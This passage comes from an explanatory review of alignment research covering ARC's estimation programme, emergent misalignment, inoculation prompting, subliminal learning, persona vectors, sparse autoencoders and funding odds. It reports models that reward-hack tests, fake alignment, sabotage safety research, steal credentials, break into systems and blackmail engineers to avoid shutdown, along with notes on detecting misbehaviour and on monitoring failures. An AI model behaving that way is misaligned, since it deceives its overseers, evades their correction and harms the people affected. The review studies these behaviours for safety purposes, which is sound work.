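ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on other random problems, such as estimating how many solutions a random logical formula has. But none of these objects has been trained. In a trained network, a few departures from the bell curve may matter a great deal, and the present method provides no way to identify which ones to track. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a rule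 for updating the explanation after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

### Rare outputs of small language models

ARC had already tested estimation methods on trained networks. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a given token would be the top prediction of one-, two- and four-layer language models on random inputs, such as strings of English words or pieces of Python code. They chose tokens whose probabilities, measured over 4.3 billion runs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs.

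Two of the methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for this. Another, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the model's final internal state into two parts and treats them as independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The table gives average losses, where 0 is perfect.

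| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each token treated separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, tokens treated together | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Even the best result for four layers, a score of 1.48, was rough. An estimator would get the same score if it always gave about a quarter of the true probability, or if it always gave about eleven times the true probability.

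Importance sampling performed best, but it offers ARC little that is new because it has to find inputs that produce the bad output, as people who attack models to test them already do. It fails when such inputs are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. It is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. QLD doesn't need to find an input, but its accuracy levelled off when Wu and Hilton gave it many more runs, which showed that the two parts were not really independent.

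Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticise how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. Many estimates were exactly zero, where the loss is undefined, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that allows zeros, and a new estimator that approaches a rare event through a series of more common ones, much as six successive one-in-ten steps lead to a one-in-a-million event. When the loss penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new estimator beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When the loss penalised underestimates far more, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate, which someone checking for catastrophes might prefer.

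### Explaining a network with 32 weights

ARC has since studied much smaller trained networks in more detail. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) collects networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC counts such a network as explained, for practical purposes, when the network's accuracy can be estimated from its weights at least as efficiently as by running it on sampled inputs.

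| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | no |

For the smallest network, ARC's researchers divided the possible pairs of numbers into six regions and checked each one. The network is always right in four of them, but in the other two the boundary between its answers is off by about one part in 2,048. This implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

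The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the calculation, so this approach can't work for the network with 432 weights. The researchers instead studied that network's individual neurons and found that five of the sixteen track the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out a recent one. Most of the other neurons are more densely connected. ARC used the same idea to build a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate, but that doesn't explain the trained one. A reader of Christiano's post reports having calculated the trained network's accuracy exactly from its weights, but hasn't made the code public.

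Christiano estimates that frontier models have trillions of weights. Even a model with one trillion has about 31 billion times as many as the largest network that ARC more or less understands. The structure that training adds is also an obstacle, because nobody can yet handle it in a general way. Without that structure, ARC can predict average outputs well even for the random networks with four hidden layers, which have 327,680 weights. On the five-step scale, ARC's calculations for random networks are at step 2, while ARC aims directly for step 5.

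### Christiano's two assumptions

The plan assumes that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, an idea the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle. Christiano argues for it from the history of mathematics and physics, where he says people have eventually explained essentially every such regularity. For example, simulated billiard balls may gather on one side of the table, or a search algorithm expected to work 1% of the time may work 99% of the time. A neural network is also a computation, so Christiano expects it to differ from these examples only in being far more complicated.

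This is plausible but hard to test, because when an explanation is missing, a believer can always say that nobody has found it yet. The historical record may also be biased, since a regularity whose only explanation had a billion terms would probably not have made it into a textbook.

The plan also assumes that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity. Christiano considers this assumption much riskier than the first, and gives it less than even odds. One reason to believe it is that mathematicians were able to explain by hand the patterns they found by hand, so perhaps gradient descent can explain the much more complicated patterns it finds. In *Competing with sampling*, an explaining algorithm would run alongside training and take about as long. If the two took equal time, training would cost twice as much, which ARC thinks would be well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

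Nobody knows how to set up this search, which is the approach's weak point. A loss guides training at every step, but ARC has not yet shown that a search for explanations can make similar progress on a trained network. Mathematicians are a doubtful precedent because they can choose problems that look approachable and spend decades on them.

Cryptography suggests that some explanations may be impossible to find from a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that an observer with realistic computing power can learn nothing from its code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, the explanation would exist, but the weights would not help anyone find it. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each structure as it forms, much as Timaeus does with the LLC. But *A Mike's-Eye View* concedes that ARC does not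 have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure would be a serious warning.

The network with 432 weights is some evidence against the assumption, because gradient descent found it and ARC has not explained it despite a good deal of effort. The evidence is weak, however, because ARC's researchers worked largely by hand and the assumption is about an automated search that nobody has built.

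ARC would also have to decide what to predict. Its detector must recognise a catastrophe even when a cleverer model is trying to hide it. One reader objected to Christiano that nothing in a network's weights determines whether an action serves a person's purposes. Christiano suggests predicting what people would find if they shut down all the AI systems and investigated. He thinks good answers to such questions would provide most of what is needed, but admits the approach is "far from bulletproof".

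## Which alignment techniques in use came from studying how networks learn?

People who train or audit deployed models do not yet use ARC's methods, but they do use some other techniques with roots in research on learning. A theory might have predicted such a technique, an explanation of something odd might have suggested it, or developers might have found it by trial and error and explained it later. Only the first two cases would clearly count in favour of the science of deep learning.

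### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the discovery was an accident, so no theory of training led to it.

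Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which they kept the insecure code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code was nearly the same in both cases, but the intention it implied was different. Training on harmless examples can also cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to profess unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became misaligned too.

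One explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives causal evidence for this. Its experiments identified a few directions in a model's activations (its internal activity) that four unrelated kinds of bad data had in common, and that existed before any fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning made 27.7% of answers misaligned, but removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced this to 0.0%. Adding the directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

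This shows what produces the effect, but not why training changes the whole character when a narrower change would do. The examples fit "write insecure code" as well as "be malicious", much as the three training points fitted both f₁ and f₂. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) taught a model only the narrow behaviour by adding a penalty for changing its output probabilities. Compared with this narrow solution, the broad one had a lower loss, held up better under perturbation and had more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text it first learned from.

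That finding concerns inductive bias and resembles SLT's account of why a learner prefers solutions with slack. But Soligo and colleagues were explaining an effect that was already known. Other researchers are more wary of explanations that refer to characters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* criticises explanations that treat language models like people, and proposes measuring how similar the training data already are in the original model's representations. In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still described the cause as contested, partly because differences in training setups make it hard to test the explanations against one another.

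### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, describe a remedy that developers got before researchers agreed on the cause. The trainer asks the model for the unwanted behaviour during training and leaves the request out afterwards.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by training GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on short maths problems whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish, all in capital letters. The model picked up both habits. They then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals, so it had learned only one of two habits that always appeared together in its data.

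The same technique also reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code, cheating or unpopular tastes were much less misaligned when "You are a malicious, evil assistant" preceded the training examples. They still learned the narrow behaviour, including writing insecure code, possibly because the prompt described the malice and not the code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in the other *Inoculation Prompting*, studied reward hacking, which means satisfying the check on a task without doing the task. They trained a small model, Qwen 2, on Python programs that returned the answer needed to pass the visible test. When the training prompts asked for programs that would pass only that test, the model later cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than after ordinary training. With two of the four prompts it did better than before training, although every training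 example was a cheat. It presumably still learned some Python from the examples.

Another of their experiments resembles CoinRun. The researchers trained a model on restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned the ambience had a high score and every other review had a low one. The model relied on the mention of ambience, and did badly when the researchers reversed the pattern. When they told the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambience, the best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy. The instruction changed what the model learned even though the training data still fitted the wrong rule perfectly.

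Tan and colleagues explain this by how strongly training pushes on the weights. Suppose a model can write either a secure or an insecure program, and gives the insecure one probability p. If the training example is insecure, the loss is −log p, and training pushes up the model's score for the insecure program with strength 1 − p. With no special prompt, p might be 0.01, so the push is 0.99. If a prompt asks for insecure code, p might be 0.9, so the push is only 0.1. Because the prompt makes the example less surprising, training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

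The explanation implies that the prompts which bring out the behaviour most strongly before training should also suppress it best afterwards. Wichers and colleagues tested this and found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. This gives developers a quick way to choose a prompt before training. It is a step 2 result, though a rough one, because a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation.

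The fifth case does not fit the explanation well. None of the prompts made the original Qwen 2 cheat, yet they still protected it in training. Wichers and colleagues point out that this model had not learned to follow instructions. The prompts may have made cheating more likely, but not by enough to show, or they may have begun to work only as the model learned to obey them. Small changes in wording also matter more than the explanation would lead us to expect. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

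Jose and Stastny (2026) ran a harder test of a related idea in *Shallow Beliefs*. If a prompt works by telling the model that cheating is acceptable, a model that already believes this should not need the prompt. They wrote about 56,000 synthetic documents describing reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in training environments, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. The model seemed convinced, as it defended the belief in debates and approved of its own cheating.

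The researchers then gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating, and measured its misalignment on ten scales. One scenario gave it the chance to frame a colleague for a securities violation. Models that learned to cheat without the documents had overall misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the training run. Models given the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, so the documents had increased misalignment. Inoculation prompts kept the ordinary model's score close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

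Jose and Stastny think that documents can create new associations but can't easily break existing ones, such as the link between cheating and bad character. In support of this, documents that linked cheating to particular ethical stances produced models that cheated and held those stances. Their result is a warning about evaluating a model's beliefs by asking it questions. It also shows that the explanation of inoculation has little predictive power so far, since the same message works in a prompt but backfires in a document.

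### Inoculation in production

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of the effects of reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models in programming environments they knew allowed cheating, and gave the models hints about how to cheat. According to Jose and Stastny, the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to be aligned. A system prompt that described cheating as acceptable prevented this broader misalignment more reliably than the other remedies in the study, although the models still cheated.

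Inoculation prompting has clearly reached step 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 says the company has used inoculation prompts in "a significant subset" of its coding environments since it trained Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Those two models came out in May 2025, months before the October papers.

The order of events suggests that theory contributed little to inoculation prompting. Anthropic was using inoculation prompts before anyone published the explanation about surprise, and Wichers and colleagues present their mathematical account of the mechanism in an appendix and call it a possible one. The closest thing to a published origin is the security-course control, which showed in early 2025 that changing the apparent reason for a behaviour could change what a model learns from it. Tan and colleagues treat that control as a kind of inoculation. At most, an experiment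 on why models generalise badly pointed towards a way to make them generalise better.

Others have reproduced the main effect. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly 100% of the time with an inoculation prompt and almost never after it was removed. The one exception is an outside replication of Anthropic's study, in which Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit on the models they tested. Choosing the prompt may be part of the difficulty. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, one of the method's inventors reports being surprised that such simple prompts had worked, and Jose and Stastny cite later evidence that complex traits need specific prompts. Specific prompts are hard to write for cheats that nobody has thought of yet.

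A more serious weakness, found by Dubiński and colleagues, is that inoculated models could look aligned in standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the one used in training. Even a prompt with the opposite meaning could set off the misbehaviour if its form was similar. Tan and colleagues had already seen "You write secure code" bring out misalignment in a model inoculated against insecure code. The behaviour seems to stay in the model and appear when a prompt contains the right cue. Training on the model's own answers, as reinforcement learning does, reduced the problem in these experiments but didn't remove it.

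The alternatives that Dubiński and colleagues tested have the same flaw. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when they asked for the answer as a Python string. They trained another model on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. It behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. An auditor who didn't know that the poisoned recipes were all for fish would have little reason to test prompts about fishing.

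Inoculation also does not prevent reward hacking itself. Claude Opus 4.5 still cheated in 55% of attempts at deliberately impossible tasks, and in 35% when the prompt told it not to. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew to be open to cheating. In simulations, the model stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. It behaved well in tests that had no obvious grader, which made its misalignment very hard to detect. They recommend using inoculation prompts only while also trying to break the training environments and monitoring what models do in them.

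### Subliminal learning

Filtering the training data is another defence against unwanted behaviour, and in 2025 Cloud and colleagues found a case where it fails. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. They told one language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes developed a preference for cats too. A filter for mentions of cats would have removed nothing, because the numbers contained none.

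Here mathematics has more to offer. Cloud and colleagues' theorem concerns a teacher and a student that start from the same weights, and the straight-line approximation behind the neural tangent kernel is enough to show the idea. Suppose the teacher has taken one small gradient step, d, that made it fonder of cats. On some unrelated input x, its output has changed by about ∇f(x) · d. A student that imitates this output takes a step in proportion to

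(∇f(x) · d) ∇f(x)

The dot product of this with d shows how far the student moves in the teacher's direction. It equals (∇f(x) · d)², which can't be negative. For example, with two weights, if d = (1, 0) and ∇f(x) = (0.6, 0.8), the student's step is proportional to 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48). That is 0.36 in the direction that made the teacher like cats and 0.48 sideways. Inputs on any subject can change how far the student moves in the teacher's direction, but they can't make it move the opposite way.

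The argument depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. If the student started from different weights, its slopes ∇f(x) would differ from the teacher's, and the result would not have to be positive. Developers often train one model on the output of another, and the two may share a base model. If the teacher has a hidden flaw, the student could then inherit it through text that passes every inspection. The theorem suggests that developers should track which model wrote their data and which weights it shares with the student, as well as what the data contain.

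But the theorem gives only a direction, and only for a small step. It can't be used to predict how strong the effect will be after a long run, when the straight-line approximation may have failed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of extra ones. If so, training that changes all the weights may be much safer. The clearest demonstrations can't settle the question because they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works. Tan and colleagues have early evidence that inoculation prompts can also block the transfer.

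Subliminal learning has so far provided a warning rather than an alignment technique. A surprising experiment drew attention to it, and mathematical theory then played a modest but useful role by identifying a condition that developers can check.

### Persona vectors

If fine-tuning can change a model's character, developers would like to notice while it is happening. Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed persona vectors for this purpose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the method. It needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. From this, an automated procedure collects the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, for instance under instructions to be evil and to be kind. The persona vector is the difference between the averages:

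v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then v = (2, 0), and only the first number is related to the trait. A developer can track the model's average activation along v during fine-tuning. A steady drift suggests that the model's character is changing, perhaps before anyone has asked a question that would reveal the change. A developer can also alter the model by adding αv to its activations, using a negative α to weaken the trait.

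Chen and colleagues also steered activations during training. This resembles inoculation, since supplying a trait from outside reduces the pressure to build it into the weights. The experiments on the persona subspace also support intervening during training, because removing the shared directions from the activations during fine-tuning prevented the misalignment, while editing the weights afterwards left the disposition in place. However, Jose and Stastny warn that steering or special prompts can distort the attempts a model learns from in reinforcement learning, for example by making it discover a cheat sooner.

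Persona vectors build on an earlier idea about how networks work, the common assumption in interpretability that features correspond to directions. That assumption was based on experiments rather than theory. Anthropic used a related tool, emotion vectors, in its April 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model.

### From a toy model to sparse autoencoders

The best case for a simple theory comes from work on why many individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes a network hard to read. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) offered an explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more features than there are numbers in its activations.

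A small example shows when this helps. Suppose a network has to store two features in a single number. Each feature is on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0), independently of the other. The network could use the number for the first feature and always guess p for the second, which gives an average squared error of p(1 − p). Or it could add 1 for the first feature and subtract 1 for the second, so that a positive number means the first is on and a negative number means the second is. This works without error unless both are on. Then they cancel out and the network gets both wrong, so the average squared error is 2p².

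| Probability that a feature is on | Error when storing one | Error when storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

Storing both is better whenever p is below one third, and far better when features are rare. Most things a language model has to represent, such as a given person or a rule of French grammar, are absent from most texts, so we would expect a lot of superposition.

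The toy model also suggests how to undo the packing. If few features are active at once, researchers can try to recover them with a second network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, then rebuilds the activations from that list. Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and having many numbers active at once. Researchers then label each number by looking at the texts that activate it.

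Anthropic has used SAEs in several audits. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later in training, the model became more likely to recognise when it was being tested, and features related to evaluation became more active. The auditors then steered the model along those features to see how it would behave when its awareness of being tested was changed, which no ordinary test could have shown them.

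Auditors compared an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 with the finished model and looked at the ten features that had grown most. On tests that tempted the model to blackmail someone or frame someone for a crime, a feature for storytelling prose had the second-largest increase. Anthropic considers the meaning unclear. The model may increasingly have treated the tests as fiction, which would make its good behaviour on them less reassuring. The auditors also noticed that a feature they had labelled as goal-directed AI behaviour was very often active on one of Anthropic's inoculation prompts, which told the model to maximise its score.

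So SAEs are also at step 4, but their findings have mostly been hints. They have also done badly in tests of their practical value. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than simpler methods on practical tasks such as recognising harmful requests, which contributed to a change in its research strategy. The main method it compared them with was the linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations whose weights researchers fit to labelled examples. These results matter less for audits than for classifiers, because an auditor has to know what to look for and have examples of it to build a probe, whereas an SAE can turn up a feature that nobody thought of. But developers who know what they want to detect have little reason to use an SAE.

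Newer tools may be replacing them even in audits. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. Its main interpretability tools were natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in paragraphs of text, and a "template lens", which compares an activation with those that usually precede a given word. These tools gave only weak evidence that one model's statements didn't match its internal state. The investigators trusted reading the models' reasoning and asking them questions more than they trusted these tools. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed signs of misbehaviour this serious.

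When a reader of his review of Simon and colleagues called deep learning theory impressive, Chan replied that the toy model had arguably been more productive than all of it, since at least one frontier laboratory uses variants of SAEs in production. He said the toy model had also needed far less mathematics, and that the useful part had not come from the more mathematical work on superposition.

For alignment he seems to be right, because the best product of deep learning theory, μP, serves mainly to make training cheaper. But his standard is how much a tool is used, and people can use a tool heavily without learning much from it. The toy model is also theory by most definitions. Like work on deep linear networks, it simplifies a network until one can work out what it should do, and then yields a prediction about larger networks. Unlike that work, the toy model was about what a trained network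 contains, which is what an auditor wants to know.

### Experiments on the training itself

Much of the recent progress in alignment training has come from a plainer kind of research. In tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes. Anthropic's alignment training might have rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or the alignment training might have left a gap. They settled mainly on the gap. Nearly all of the alignment training had consisted of conversations, while in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools.

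They tried to close it with different training data for Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often the model misbehaved in three such tests:

| Added training data | Size (million tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with good ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 | about 3% |
| More of the data with reasoning | 85 | about 1% |
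| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 | about 1% |

The advice in the last row looked quite unlike the tests, but matching its effect took 28 times as much data designed to resemble them. The advice also improved behaviour more on a broader assessment. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have), misbehaviour rose to 19%. Training on explanations of why an action is right seems to generalise better than training on examples of the action alone.

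In an experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. This is hard to reconcile with Jose and Stastny's result, in which documents about cheating failed to override what the model had already learned. Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came partly from expectations the model had absorbed from science fiction, so their documents also had to override earlier learning, and they largely succeeded. The models, the documents and the later training all differed between the two experiments. No theory yet explains which difference mattered, so developers still have to test each dataset.

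Anthropic has used these methods in training its released models, so they also reach step 4, and they also got there through experiments. The surprising results behind emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting came from large models, as did the evidence for *Teaching Claude Why*. SAEs came from work on small networks and simple arithmetic. Formal mathematics has so far explained part of one effect, subliminal learning, after an experiment had revealed it.

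Whether this counts as a success for the science of deep learning depends on the definition. Hobbhahn's would include nearly all of it, since he asked for testable hypotheses but didn't require them to be mathematical. A definition limited to learning mechanics or SLT would exclude most of it, since those theories played no part.

The broader definition is more natural, because these experiments are about how training data determine behaviour on new inputs, which is the field's central question. But it makes the field's successes poor evidence for its mathematical branches. Inoculation prompting is a good reason to expect more from careful experiments on how large models generalise, but it is very little evidence about whether SLT or learning mechanics will produce anything comparable.

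## How rarely and how slowly is this research expected to pay off?

The mathematical branches have produced too few alignment results for anyone to estimate their chance of success from their track record. Estimates rest instead on judgment, mostly that of people already committed to the work. Paul Christiano has given numerical estimates.

### Christiano's odds for ARC

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano starts with the chance that anyone will need what ARC is trying to build. He guesses a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. In the other 70–80% of cases, the methods would work if developers applied them well enough, but he thinks developers may well fall short, so he is not predicting a 70–80% chance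 of safety.

Christiano then gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. To reach them, ARC would need an automatic and efficient way to explain trained models, including models trained on real-world data, and would have to use the resulting estimates to answer questions that researchers couldn't feasibly answer by sampling. He thinks reaching them would cut the risk of an AI takeover "by a lot". Including smaller ways the work might help, he expects ARC's next few years to reduce the risk by a couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

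That is a fall of 0.4 percentage points, or 2% of the risk. Christiano doesn't show how a 10% chance of success becomes a 2% reduction, but some invented numbers show one way it could:

0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02

Here 0.10 is the chance of success, 0.5 is the share of the risk that success would remove, and 0.4 is the chance that the success would not have come in time without ARC's work over the next few years. Technical evidence can inform estimates of the first two factors, but the third is harder to know because it depends on what other researchers, and increasingly AI systems, would have done anyway.

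Christiano claims that few other projects offer as much as a 2% reduction in risk, and that many projects this good would add up. If fifty projects each removed 2% of the remaining risk, the total would fall from 20% to 20% × 0.98⁵⁰, or about 7.3%. This assumes that fifty such projects exist and that their benefits don't overlap, and neither is obvious.

He also thinks that if ARC's bet fails, there is a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months, because the bet is specific enough to test. ARC's staff could then move on to other work, so the bet puts less of their time at risk than its odds suggest. Suppose that half of all failures would become apparent within a year, and that a programme on its way to success would never look like a failure. If no sign of failure appeared in the first year, the chance of success would rise from 10% to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18%.

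But people have to recognise bad news and act on it, and a researcher can usually find a reason to carry on. ARC has so far failed to explain its network with 432 weights, but even that is only weak evidence. Christiano says explaining networks of this kind would be a huge milestone, so outsiders can at least watch for that.

Christiano's 10% may be too high, since he runs ARC and was recruiting for it in the same post. The people who lead a research programme are also usually the ones who rate its chances highest, so even their honest estimates will tend to be too high. Still, 10% is a modest figure for a recruiting pitch. It matches the riskier of Karnofsky's two imaginary grants, the one with a 90% chance of achieving nothing. An outsider couldn't tell from the history of alignment theory whether the true figure is 10% or 1%. If it were 1% and the other factors in the illustration stayed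 the same, the reduction would be 0.04 percentage points instead of 0.4.

Other researchers have been vaguer. Resolution, the nonprofit that Timaeus helped found, says it knows of no approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself. Neither this statement nor the doubts that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expressed in *You Are What You Eat* show whether the chance of success is nearer 1% or 30%.

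### The odds that anyone will need it

The value of a backup plan depends on how likely the main plan is to fail, and researchers disagree widely about that. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes two who have become much less worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes, since progress has been smooth and no single new model is likely to gain a decisive advantage over the rest. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

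If the risk is 5–8%, a programme that removes 2% of that risk lowers it by only 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points. The comparison is rough because Dalrymple's figure is for extinction and Christiano's is for takeover. Garriga-Alonso's argument would lower the programme's value further, since it implies that the world will have time to develop new methods after seeing the old ones fail.

Christiano doesn't expect to learn much from watching AI models fail. He points to a model that tried to hack into the AI company Hugging Face to get a reward, and says that a model that would try to take over the US government needn't differ from it in any conceptually surprising way. It would just be more capable. If so, we can already see the problem, and waiting for a worse example won't make it easier to solve.

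One reader of Christiano's post thinks he is far too optimistic about existing methods. The reader believes that most of what developers call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks vaguely associated with good behaviour, and that no technique now in use has a real chance of scaling further. If so, a backup plan would be much more valuable, but ARC's would be no more likely to work. Christiano replied that he counts such training among existing techniques and thinks it is more likely to help than the reader does.

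*Why I funded PIBBSS* gives the same reasoning for a donor's $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, an organisation that brings academics from other fields into AI safety. The donor expects some of its exploratory research to have a low chance of success, but thinks it might be critical if things go worse than expected or if there is more time than expected. Speculative theory is most needed if AI is hard to align, but it is least likely to be ready in time if AI also develops quickly.

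### What a portfolio can and can't do

A funder who thinks each bet will probably fail can still reasonably fund several. If ten independent bets each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the ten bets are perfectly correlated, they succeed or fail together, so the funder pays for ten bets but has the same 10% chance of success as with one.

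Real programmes fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose ten bets are independent except that they all rely on one assumption, such as that people can work out the structure of trained networks in time. In the table, each bet's overall chance of success stays at 10%, while the share of the uncertainty that comes from the assumption varies.

| Chance that the assumption is true | Each bet's chance if it is true | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
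|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

The last column can never exceed the first, however many bets a funder adds. In the third row, ten bets already give almost the full 20%, so a thousand more would add almost nothing. The funder would do better to look for a bet that doesn't need the assumption.

Christiano thinks that most alignment research is highly correlated in this way. One large part aims to shape how models generalise by adjusting the details of training. All of that work could fail together if very capable models start "training-gaming", or doing whatever training is most likely to reinforce, however developers set up the details. Another part aims to stop malicious behaviour with monitoring and control. Those methods could all fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour without trustworthy advice, even when someone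 points it out. A third part aims to detect misalignment, but a developer who finds it will still need one of the other two approaches to fix it.

On this view, patterning and inoculation prompting are similar, although patterning came out of singular learning theory (SLT) and inoculation prompting came out of practice. Both rely on a model's generalisation being sensitive to something that developers can easily change. ARC instead hopes to build a loss that covers situations nobody can sample in the laboratory, and Christiano expects this to work even if ordinary training always leads to training-gaming. A funder who already supports SLT would therefore get some diversification from supporting ARC, even though both study how networks generalise.

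Both still need time, developers who will adopt the results, and future systems that are neural networks trained by something like gradient descent. ARC's main risk is that nobody can find good explanations of trained networks, in which case the most ambitious kind of mechanistic interpretability would fail too. Christiano says people should analyse that work in the same way as ARC's plan. The science of deep learning therefore probably offers a handful of independent bets on alignment, fewer than its list of sub-fields would suggest, and the 65% figure is too optimistic for it.

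Resolution describes its programme as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail". It is interested in learning theory, game theory, the kind of estimation ARC studies, research on models' personas, and scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work people can't easily judge. But its case for putting them in one organisation relies more on how these areas could help one another than on their being independent bets. For example, in debate, a form of scalable oversight, two AI systems argue before a judge, and theorists try to prove that the best strategy for both is to be honest. Such a proof is useless if practical training never reaches that strategy, and learning theory might show whether it does.

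The 65% chance holds only if one success is enough. If a usable result needs two successes out of the ten independent bets, the chance falls to 26%. Resolution would answer that a partial success in one area can supply what a partial success in another lacks. That is possible, and the founders say they came to believe it through joint work between Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute, but they have not yet given an example of two partial results that combined into a complete one.

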